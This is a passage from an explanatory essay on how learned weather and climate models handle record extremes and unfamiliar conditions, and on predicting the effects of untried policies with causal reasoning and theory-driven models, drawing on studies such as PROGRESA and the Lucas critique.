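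Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

However, unlike a random forest, these networks have no hard upper limit on the temperatures they can forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, GraphCast forecast heat above the old record in 3,888 cases, fewer than the 5,489 forecast by HRES and the 7,754 recorded in ERA5.

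### Why a forecast of the average misses extremes

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast a single value for each place and time, and are trained to minimise squared error or a similar loss. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so it must underestimate events selected afterwards for being extreme.

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know tonight, tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39 or 40°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. On the days that break a record of 38.5°C, the high is 39 or 40°C, so the same forecast is too low by 1.5 degrees on average. On the days that break the record by more than a degree, it is too low by 2 degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

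In general, if $\mu$ is the ideal forecast of the average, $Y$ is the outcome and $u$ is the record, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu - Y \mid Y > u] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > u] < 0$$

whenever the outcome could have fallen on either side of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this and show that, for a given forecast situation, raising the threshold can only leave the shortfall unchanged or make it larger. Growing underestimation is therefore weak evidence of a cap.

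But the example does not explain why HRES did better. A physics-based run that forecast one of the five temperatures at random would also average 38°C on the record days, so it would be too low by the same amount on average. Its mean squared error would be 4.5, compared with 2.5 for the forecast of the average. HRES must have had another advantage: a tendency to forecast too much extreme weather, a favourable choice of reference data, or real information that the learned models lacked.

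Zhang and colleagues knew that scoring only the extreme days can reward a model that forecasts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. They therefore ran checks that counted false alarms too, and HRES still came out ahead. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked at the problem again with forecasts for 2022. (The second author is Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study.) They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer learned model, Aurora. Their results for record heat were:

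| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES caught more records, partly because it forecast far more of them. It generally scored best of the four models when false alarms were ignored, but it scored worst at longer lead times when a false alarm was penalised three times as much as a comparable miss. The right weighting depends on who is using the forecast, since a city that can open cooling centres cheaply should mind false alarms less than one that would have to evacuate a hospital.

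Biegert and colleagues also separated the information in each forecast from its calibration, meaning how well the forecast values match what tends to follow them. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and most of the differences in score came from calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that GraphCast and FuXi are more informative than HRES in most settings after statistical recalibration. Its method recalibrates each forecast on the same data used to score it, so it measures the best a forecaster could achieve.

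### Which record of the weather counts as true

The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of score. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues picked the records from ERA5 and measured the learned models' errors against it, but they measured HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state of each HRES forecast. Researchers often do this because each model aims to match its own data. But a value picked for being extreme in ERA5 will often be less extreme in the operational analysis, so the selection effect here falls mainly on the learned models.

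Van Velthoven and colleagues separated the two choices. For the same ERA5 records in 2020, they calculated every model's error two days ahead against each dataset in turn:

| Records (from ERA5) | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | Learned models | 1.42 to 1.48 | 1.40 to 1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 |
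| Cold (°C) | Learned models | 1.91 to 2.26 | about 1.7 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | Learned models | 1.50 to 1.60 | 1.43 to 1.53 |

The learned models had smaller temperature errors than HRES in one column and larger errors in the other, even though the forecasts and events were the same. For wind, HRES had the smaller error in both columns, and it still did when the researchers selected the records from the operational analysis instead. The finding that learned models underestimate record winds is therefore more robust than the finding about heat.

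The mismatch does not explain all of HRES's advantage on temperature. Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the operational analysis both to pick the records and to measure the errors, and HRES was again more accurate. But that analysis comes from ECMWF's forecasting system, and Biegert and colleagues point out that this arguably gives HRES a slight advantage.

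### Forecasts that give a range

Newer learned models produce an ensemble of forecasts, as ECMWF's physics-based system does. Researchers can then check what probability the ensemble gave to a record-breaking event, instead of comparing an average with a single physical run.

Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, both from Google, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. WeatherNext 2 had 64 ensemble members and WeatherGen, the operational version of a model called GenCast, had 56. They treated the operational analysis as the truth. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

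On 19 July 2022, for example, London broke its local temperature record. The temperature was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours ahead and all 50 made 36 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen's, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

However, a simple statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses. For each grid cell and lead time, Wessel and colleagues used the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a six-constant formula that adjusts the ensemble's average and spread. After the correction, only 9–16% of the records fell above every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Much of the raw ensemble's failure therefore came from forecasts that were too cool and too close together, which is weak evidence against the model's equations.

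The correction also made the ensemble forecast too many records. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), penalizes both missed records and false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%.

The learned models' advantage shrinks when forecasts are compared with station measurements. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of heat records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some times of day. The records identified in ERA5 often differ from those in the operational analysis. For 2022, ERA5 contained about 623,000 and the operational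 analysis about 796,000, with only 317,000 in common.

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage lasts as the weather moves further past the record. They tested four learned ensembles on 2022, mainly against ERA5, and measured how far the weather passed the record relative to the normal year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme at that place. Their main score covers both the probability that the weather passes a threshold and how far past it the weather goes.

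In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the four learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one at the old record and 55–62% better at two units beyond it. Most of the gain at the higher level came from avoiding false alarms, although a gain that grows beyond the record seems to be the opposite of what a cap would produce. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often, and the score also counts every case in which nothing extreme happened. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme. On those 28, a score of the whole forecast was 18% worse for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble. The benchmark's developers warn that some of the heat advantage may reflect differences between ERA5's climate and that of the physics-based model.

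The evidence on cold is better, with 203 cases at two units beyond the record. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four learned ensembles had smaller errors on these cases than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half as large.

The learned ensembles' advantage was less consistent for wind. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of the four were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but the fourth, a deliberately small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two units beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only one learned ensemble was still better.

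### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Learned models similarly forecast some aspects of tropical cyclones well and others badly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 cyclones with peak sustained winds of at least 64 knots. They started the forecasts for each storm about 12 hours before its first recorded wind observation, then measured how densely each ensemble's predicted positions clustered around the storm's actual position.

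In the 2025 season, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that had enough usable forecasts. The operational version of GenCast beat the same ensemble on 78%. For 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast did so on 68% of 106 storms. But Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles.

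Both learned models underestimated peak winds in 2025, at least at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The training data probably contributed, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds and the learned models' storms resembled ERA5's even after further training on the operational analysis. A network can fail on intense storms because they are too weak in its training data, which is a different problem from being unable to extrapolate.

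FGN and GenCast both reproduced the tendency for cyclones with lower central pressure to have stronger winds. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN's training scored each variable at each location separately, so its loss did not require this relation. The study covers only storms that occurred, so it cannot show how often each model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

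### How unfamiliar a record is

According to the first premise, data determine a flexible learner's output only near the data. Learned models still forecast many records well, partly because many records are close to the data. Zhang and colleagues count a case as extrapolation if at least one variable is outside its past range for that place and month. But the learned models train on the whole globe and the whole year, and a record for March may be an ordinary temperature for June or for March in another country. According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm's dynamics resembled those of past extremes in other regions.

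These results don't refute the premise, because most local records test it only mildly. Sun and colleagues ran a harder test by removing strong cyclones from all regions of the training data, and the network failed it. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. A count of broken records can therefore overstate or understate how far conditions are from a model's training data.

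The second premise, that people will use models in conditions their data don't cover, applies differently to weather and climate. Heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate, so weather forecasters meet new conditions. But they can keep adding recent years to the training data. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to 2021. This is Breiman's remedy for change, and it works for next week's forecast but not for projecting the climate of 2080, because there is no data from 2080 to add.

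### A seasonal test for climate models

Climate scientists use physics-based models to simulate decades of weather under rising greenhouse gas levels. These simulations take a lot of computing time, so researchers train faster machine-learning models, called emulators, to imitate all or part of a climate model. A hybrid climate model, for example, calculates large-scale winds from equations and uses an emulator to estimate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes.

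Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, first checked how far the climate has already moved. They took four global monthly averages from ERA5, including temperature and precipitation, and compared the years 1979 to 1988 with each later period. One of their measures was the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are two random months from one period, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from another, it is

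$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert$$

This measure is zero if the two periods have the same distribution and grows as their distributions diverge. The evidence of a shift strengthened as the periods got further apart.

No one can test an emulator on the real future, so the researchers trained emulators on one season and tested them on the others. The laws of physics are the same in every season, but temperature, humidity and sunlight differ.

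To check that a change of season can stand in for climate change, they trained 200 small networks to predict monthly precipitation from temperature, atmospheric pressure patterns and moisture. The networks that performed best under a change of season also tended to perform best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This relation was statistically significant in three of four regions. It was unreliable where climate change had made too little difference to separate good networks from bad ones.

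The main test used ClimSim, a dataset from a ten-year climate simulation in which the correct outputs come from a detailed physics-based cloud model. The team tested seven emulator designs, including the five best entries from a public competition. They trained one model for each combination of design, region (four), season (four) and random starting point (three). This produced 336 models and 1,008 results on seasons absent from the training data.

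Some seasons are harder to predict than others. To allow for this, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divided each error by the error of the same design trained on the season in question. If $f_i$ is an emulator trained on season $i$, $X_j$ is the test data from season $j$, and $L$ is the average error, then

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{L(f_i(X_j))}{L(f_j(X_j))}$$

A relative error of 1 means that training on the wrong season did no harm. For all seven designs, the relative error generally rose with the energy distance between the seasons. The correlations between this distance and the logarithm of the relative error were moderate (0.34 to 0.54), so the size of the shift leaves most of the variation unexplained. In one exception, emulators trained on September to November predicted changes in low-level cloud during June to August better than emulators trained on June to August did. This happened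 because the range of cloud changes in September to November contains almost all of the range in June to August, so the training data covered almost all of the test conditions despite the different season.

The researchers then compared several ways to predict the radiation reaching the ground. The first was a physical model with 38 constants. For sunlight, it multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{absorbed sunlight} = S \times \mu_0^{\gamma} \times T \times (1 - \alpha)$$

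Here $S$ is the incoming sunlight, $\mu_0$ depends on the sun's height, $T$ is the fraction that gets through the air, and $\alpha$ is the fraction reflected. The constant $\gamma$ and the constants in the formulas for $T$ and $\alpha$ come from the data. The model has separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies and blends them according to how cloudy it is. It uses other formulas for heat radiation from the atmosphere.

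The physical model had the lowest relative error when trained on June to August and tested on every season, but it was the least accurate within the training season. An ordinary neural network with 8.4 million constants was accurate within that season but much less accurate outside it.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also built a compromise from four smaller networks, one for each combination of clear or cloudy sky and sunlight or heat radiation. Each network received only the inputs that matter for its task, and the fitted physical model determined how to blend the clear and cloudy results. This design held up better in other seasons than the ordinary networks and was much more accurate within the training season than the physical model. Knowing which inputs matter, and when, therefore helped even without an equation to link them.

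However, a model can have a low relative error and still be inaccurate. The measure compares each design with itself, so a model that is equally poor in every season scores a perfect 1. The physical model's robustness in the seasonal test therefore does not by itself show that the model is accurate. The lottery study avoided this problem by comparing each imported model with the best local model of any kind.

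The seasonal test is also an imperfect substitute for a test in a changed climate, whichever score is used. Seasons differ mainly because of sunlight, and every year contains all of them, whereas a future climate differs because people have added greenhouse gases. The simulated decade in ClimSim has a stable climate. An emulator could therefore pass the seasonal test and still get the cause of warming wrong. One climate emulator, for example, failed to separate the effect of sea temperature from that of carbon dioxide.

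## Predicting the effect of an action never tried

Many people use climate models to predict what would happen if they changed something, such as how much carbon dioxide they emit. The second premise of the argument for danger covers cases like this, where people rely on a fitted model to choose actions that nobody has tried. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because a forecast does not change the weather.

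A model can wrongly predict the effect of an untried action even when all its inputs have familiar values. The essay *Gears vs Behavior* describes a closed gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. With hundreds of thousands of measurements, a flexible learner can predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's almost perfectly. Suppose the box also has a switch that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever flipped it. Anyone who opens the box can see what the switch does, but the measurements contain no information about it, so the model will still predict that the wheel turns after someone flips it.

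### Observation and intervention

An intervention is an action that changes a system, as opposed to just observing it. Suppose 200 unemployed people can choose to attend a job-training course, and half of them are keen to find work and half are less keen. The course raises everyone's chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 70% for the keen people and from 20% to 30% for the others. However, 80 of the keen people enrol and only 20 of the others do.

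Of the 100 people who take the course, 62 find a job, compared with 28 of the 100 who don't. A forecaster guessing whether a particular person found work should use the 34-point gap, because attendance both indicates keenness and helps people find work. An official deciding whether to make everyone attend should expect a gain of only 10 points, because 40% would find a job if nobody attended and 50% would if everybody did.

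Keenness is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both who takes the course and who finds a job. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. If $X$ is 1 for people who take the course and $Y$ is 1 for people who find a job, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=0] = 0.34$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=0)] = 0.10$$

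where $do$ means that someone sets $X$ from outside instead of observing it. More data won't close the gap between these numbers. A flexible learner fitted to a million such people would estimate the 62% and the 28% more precisely, and a held-out test would confirm both. The glucose forecasts described earlier probably went wrong in this way, with meals as the confounder.

If the analyst has recorded the confounder $Z$, there is a correction:

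$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_z P(Z=z)\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, Z=z]$$

This compares people only within the same group, keen or not, then weights each comparison by the group's share of the population. It gives the right answer only if $Z$ covers everything that confounds the comparison. A randomised trial avoids that requirement. If a lottery decides who takes the course, keen people will be about equally common among those who take it and those who don't, and the simple difference between the two will be close to 10 points.

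*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes how badly such corrections can perform. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde took data from a randomised trial of a training programme, replaced the control group with people from general surveys, and applied several standard corrections. The estimates disagreed with one another and were often far from the trial's result. Later researchers came closer when their comparison group lived in the same local labour markets as the participants and answered the same survey, and when they had detailed data on what led people to join. Economists still disagree about when such methods can replace a trial.

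### The Lucas critique

Even after confounders are removed, a fitted causal relation can change when policy changes, a problem the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. His best-known example was the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of data in which prices and wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Some economists had taken it to mean that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a change of policy will change the pattern.

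A small example shows the problem. Suppose that output responds only to inflation that people did not expect. If $y$ is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected, then

$$y = 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

In the past, inflation has varied between −1% and 5% around an average of 2%, and people have expected 2% every year. An analyst who has data only on inflation and output will fit the line

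$$y = 0.5\,\pi - 1$$

which matches every past year exactly. According to this line, a permanent move to 5% inflation will raise output by 1.5%. In the first year it might, if people still expect 2%. Once they expect 5%, the gain is $0.5 \times (5 - 5) = 0$, and the country has higher inflation with nothing to show for it. If the central bank then returns to 2% while people still expect 5%, output will fall 1.5% *below* normal.

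The prediction failed because the central bank changed the rule that produced inflation, and people changed their expectations in response. Extrapolation in the inputs was not the cause, since inflation had reached 5% before, and neither was a confounder, since surprise inflation really did raise output. The line would have scored perfectly in a held-out test on past years. A random forest would have made the same mistake. Adding expectations as an input would not have helped, because they were 2% in every year of the data.

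Predicting the result requires a theory in which only unexpected inflation matters and people eventually notice a lasting change in policy. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had published models with these features before the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high. *Gears vs Behavior* presents that decade as a failure of a purely statistical model and a success for Friedman's and Phelps's models. Some Keynesian economists have disputed this and attributed most of the trouble to other causes, so this famous episode is weaker evidence than it may seem, although Lucas's logical point does not depend on it.

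One practical response was to keep the existing models of the economy and change how they handled expectations. Economists had usually simulated a new policy as if people would go on forming their expectations in the old way. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* instead uses versions of two established models to simulate different rates of money growth, assuming that people's expectations adjust to each rate.

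### A school subsidy in Mexico

Economies rarely provide a clean test of such theories because many things change at once. Mexico provided one in 1997, when its government introduced PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly assigned the programme to 320 of 506 villages, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing those villages with the other 186. On average, families received about a quarter of their income from the programme, mostly as the school subsidy.

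Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, asked whether a theory of family decisions could have predicted the effect. They fitted their model only to families in the control villages and to families in the other villages before the payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy. Schools charged no tuition either, so the model's estimates could not rely on differences in price as a substitute for differences in subsidy.

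A curve fitted to such data cannot predict the effect of the subsidy. A subsidy column in a random forest's training data would contain zero in every row. No tree could split on it, so the forest would predict the same attendance whatever the government paid.

Todd and Wolpin got around this by using children's wages. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned, and these earnings vary from family to family. The idea is clearest in a simplified model that they published later. Let $n$ be the family's other income, $e$ the child's possible earnings, $g$ the grant, and $s$ a number that is 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can then spend

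$$n + e(1-s) + gs = (n+g) + (e-g)(1-s)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the budget of a family with no grant, except that other income is higher by $g$ and the child's earnings are lower by $g$. Suppose a family has 12,000 pesos of other income, its child could earn 6,000, and the grant is 2,000. According to the theory, this family will behave like an unsubsidised family with 14,000 pesos of other income and a child who could earn 4,000. Unsubsidised families like that may already be in the data. The theory determines which families to compare, and a flexible learner could estimate how attendance depends on wages and income, which the theory doesn't specify.

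It also requires assuming that families treat a peso of grant like a peso of wages, and that local wages are unrelated to how much parents value schooling. To separate the effect of wages from that of preferences, Todd and Wolpin relied partly on each village's distance to a city, which affects what a child can earn.

In their full model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child of school age will go to school, work for pay (from age 12) or stay at home. The couple considers how these choices affect later years as well as the current one. The model also allows for three types of household with different preferences and earning power, though one cannot tell from the data which type a given family is.

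For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys would attend school, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. Because many of these children would have attended anyway, predicting the change in attendance is a harder test. For girls in the villages that later received the subsidy, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, and the trial estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of calculation.

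The model was less accurate for boys. It predicted an increase similar to the girls', but the trial showed a smaller one that was usually not statistically significant. However, the study covered only landless families, and in the full trial boys and girls gained by similar amounts. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, though the trial's estimates for that group were imprecise.

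This is good evidence that a theory can predict the effect of a new policy from data that contain no example of it. But the test was not blind, since Todd had already helped evaluate the programme's effect on enrolment. The researchers also chose the exact form of the family's preferences partly by checking how well it fitted.

Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier comparisons between theory-driven models and ordinary statistical ones. In 1982 a firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire. Using data from before the offer, a model in which workers weigh their future income predicted the departures better than a standard statistical formula did. The other comparison, which involved no new policy, used young men's early careers to forecast their later occupations. The theory-driven model was better for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar ones. Theory therefore had a clearer advantage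 in the case where the firm had changed the incentives, though two cases can't establish a rule.

### Choosing who gets a grant in Morocco

A government that wants to copy PROGRESA can learn from Mexico's trial, but it doesn't know whether its own families will respond the same way. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways for a hypothetical planner in Morocco to choose which children to offer a grant, using the results of the Mexican trial and data on Moroccan families without grants. The paper then scored each set of choices against a real randomised trial in Morocco.

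The score includes the cost of the grants. For a child aged ten or older, a year's grant costs about 15% of what a year of schooling is worth in later earnings, and the planner pays it for every enrolled child, including those who would have enrolled anyway. If a grant would raise enrolment in some group from 60% to 80%, the gain is 0.20 years of schooling per child and the cost is $0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.12$, so the grant is worthwhile. If it would raise enrolment from 97% to 99%, the cost of about 0.15 exceeds the gain of 0.02.

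Gechter and colleagues tested four methods:

| Method | What it did | Result in Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Averages by age and sex | Applied the Mexican trial's effect for each age and sex | Among the best; offered grants to 13% of children |
| Random forest | Used many more details of each child and household in the Mexican trial | Significantly worse than the averages |
| Flexible model of family choice | Used the budget equation above, with a flexible curve for enrolment | Only slightly better than offering everyone a grant |
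| Model of family choice with a fixed form | Followed each child's prospects from year to year | Among the best; offered grants to almost nobody |

Following the forest's predictions would have meant awarding more grants than following the simple averages. Enrolment would have risen by about one percentage point more, but the extra cost exceeded the benefit. Gechter and colleagues attribute the forest's error to "contextual overfitting", meaning that it fitted differences between children that were peculiar to the Mexican programme. Cross-validation within Mexico could not have detected this. The flexible model of family choice had a correct budget equation, but its enrolment curve was too unstable, even after cross-validation, so it exaggerated the effect of the grants.

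The results support theory less than they first appear to. One of the two best methods was a table of averages with no theory of family behaviour, although it needed a trial from another country. The scoring may also have favoured the fixed-form model. By this standard, grants were barely worthwhile for any child in Morocco, so a method that wrongly predicted no effect would also have recommended no grants and scored about as well. The results are preliminary and come from a single pair of countries.

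### Sea temperature and carbon dioxide

People can misjudge the effect of changing one cause in a physical system if it has always changed together with another. The climate emulator ACE, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a neural network that imitates a physics-based model of the atmosphere in six-hour steps. Its inputs include sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) traces several of ACE's failures to these two inputs rising together in its training data.

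One earlier version was trained on simulations of the climate since 1940. When researchers warmed the sea by 4°C and left carbon dioxide unchanged, it predicted that the land would cool. In another test, they let the sea warm as it did between 1980 and 2020 but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The emulator's near-surface air temperature rose by only about 0.3°C, much too little.

Simple arithmetic shows how a model can fit its data and still predict cooling. Let $S$ be the warming of the sea in degrees, and measure the rise in carbon dioxide, $C$, in units chosen so that $C = S$ throughout the training data. Suppose the land warms by 1.5 degrees for each degree of sea warming. All three of these rules fit perfectly:

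| Rule for land warming | Prediction when $S = C = 1$ | Prediction when $S = 4$, $C = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5\,S$ | 1.5 | 6 |
| $1.5\,C$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $2\,C - 0.5\,S$ | 1.5 | −2 |

No amount of data with $C = S$ can distinguish between these rules. Unlike the move to 5% inflation, this case is extrapolation in the sense used earlier, because the training data never included a warm sea with low carbon dioxide.

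Another version was trained on simulations of climates that had settled at one, two and four times a recent level of carbon dioxide. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, most of its simulated atmosphere jumped almost at once towards the climate it had learned for the new level. In the physics-based model, the lower atmosphere warms gradually along with the sea.

Clark and colleagues repaired these faults by varying sea temperature and carbon dioxide independently. They ran nine new five-year simulations with the physics-based model. In each, the sea warmed steadily by 1°C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a new random level between a quarter and four times a central value, which was one, two or four times the recent level. They then trained a new version of ACE on a mixture of old and new simulations.

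In the 4°C test, the new version's typical error in the temperature response was only 0.22°C. It also reproduced the gradual response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. More data cannot explain the improvement, because the new version trained on 90 simulated years and the earlier ones on 120 or more. The researchers then trained the new design on 90 years without the random simulations. This version did better than the earlier ones but made much larger errors than the full version when sea temperature and carbon dioxide were strongly mismatched.

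They also tried forcing the emulator to conserve energy, which made no reliable difference in the 4°C test. It slowed the unrealistic jump after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but not enough. One correct physical law was therefore much less useful here than data in which the two causes varied independently.

But those data came from a physics-based model, and nobody can reset the real atmosphere's carbon dioxide every 30 days. Clark and colleagues point out that this kind of training is possible only when an emulator imitates another model, and the emulator inherits that model's errors. They also varied just one greenhouse gas. Methane and airborne particles can change independently of carbon dioxide, and how best to design training data for them is still an open question.

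### Whether experiments make theory unnecessary

The repair of ACE might suggest that modellers should run more experiments instead of looking for theories. Internet companies already run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke wrote in 2010 that economics had undergone a "credibility revolution" as researchers turned to trials and similar designs. A well-run trial gives an unbiased estimate of an average effect with very few assumptions. If an action is cheap, quick to show results and easy to reverse, trying it is usually better than arguing about a model.

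However, a trial measures only the actions it includes. PROGRESA's trial tested a single schedule of payments for two years, and Mexican law did not allow the government to offer different schedules to different eligible families. Todd and Wolpin used their model to compare designs that the trial had left out:

| Design | Predicted gain in years of schooling | Predicted cost per family |
|---|---|---|
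| Original subsidy | 0.54 | about 26,000 pesos |
| No payments before grade 6, larger ones afterwards | 0.68 for girls, 0.65 for boys | same as the original |
| Bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | less than the original | about 50% more |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | about a fifth of the original | roughly ten times as much |

The second design does better because almost all children attend the early grades anyway, so paying for those grades changes little. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago built a different model of the same programme, and its results also favoured moving the money to older children. The trial alone could not have ranked these designs, but because both models used its data, their agreement is weaker evidence than a new trial would be.

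An experiment can also measure a slightly different effect from the one that matters. In the inflation example, a central bank that tried 5% inflation for one year without warning would measure a 1.5% gain in output. This is the correct effect of surprise inflation, but it would be wrong to predict the same gain from a permanent policy.

In their 2023 review, Todd and Wolpin recommend using trials and theories together. Researchers can fit a model to one group in a trial and check its predictions against the other group's results, as the PROGRESA study did. If the model passes, they have some reason to trust its predictions for similar actions that the trial did not test. The check is most convincing when the modellers have not seen the held-back results beforehand, because otherwise they can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

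### What a theory assumes will stay the same

A theory can predict the effect of a new action only if some part of the system stays the same when people take that action. Economists call this structural invariance. In the PROGRESA model, families' preferences stay the same. A subsidy changes their budget, and the model recalculates their choices from those preferences.

A theory-driven model can also fail to predict the effect of an untried action. Todd and Wolpin's review gives the example of a new welfare benefit for unmarried mothers who do not work. Data from before the benefit can show how these women weigh income against time at home, but not whether they would feel ashamed to claim it. A model that leaves out shame predicts that every eligible woman who stays at home will claim the benefit. If many don't, the theory has failed for much the same reason a fitted curve would, because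 the data held no information about what changed.

The PROGRESA model also assumes that the subsidy does not change children's wages. If a national subsidy takes many children out of work, employers may have to pay those who still work more, and higher wages would draw some children back out of school. The effect of a large programme could therefore be smaller than the model predicts.

Lucas and Thomas Sargent wanted economists to estimate the preferences and technology behind people's decisions, then work out how the same people would act under a new policy. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, accepts an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that this strategy is itself vulnerable to the Lucas critique. If governments sometimes change their policies, sensible people will anticipate this, and their past behaviour will already reflect the changes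 they thought likely. Yet models of this kind usually treat a new policy as a complete surprise.

This objection means that a theory's invariance assumptions need checking too, although the fitted curve needs an even stronger assumption, that the whole observed relation will survive the change. Todd and Wolpin assumed that families in the control villages did not expect to receive the subsidy later. Such expectations could have affected behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme began. They would therefore have made the model fit 1998 less well, but it fitted both years about equally well.

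## Accurate prediction without the mechanism

Todd and Wolpin could predict the effect of a subsidy that no family had received because their model represented how families weigh school against wages. This weighing is part of the mechanism behind school attendance, which consists of the parts and causal relations that produce the observed behaviour. Many models predict well without representing any mechanism. Someone with only such a model can forecast what a system will do, but cannot explain why or work out what would happen if one of its parts changed. Here, understanding a system means knowing enough of its mechanism to explain its behaviour and work out the effects of such changes.

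### Opening the box

*Gears vs Behavior* proposes a test for whether a model represents a mechanism. Suppose the model correctly predicts everything an outside observer can see. If looking inside the system could still prove the model wrong, the model is mechanistic, or "gears-level" in the essay's terms.

Two closed gearboxes, one with three gears and one with five, can turn a wheel in exactly the same way when someone turns the crank. A flexible learner fitted to the motion of the crank and the wheel predicts the same rotation for both, and nothing found inside either box could contradict it. An engineer's drawing of three gears also predicts that rotation, but opening the box and finding five gears would show that the drawing is wrong. This extra test is useful when measurements from outside are scarce, because an engineer can check the drawing against the gears instead, and then use it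 to predict what happens if a motor turns the crank faster than any human could.

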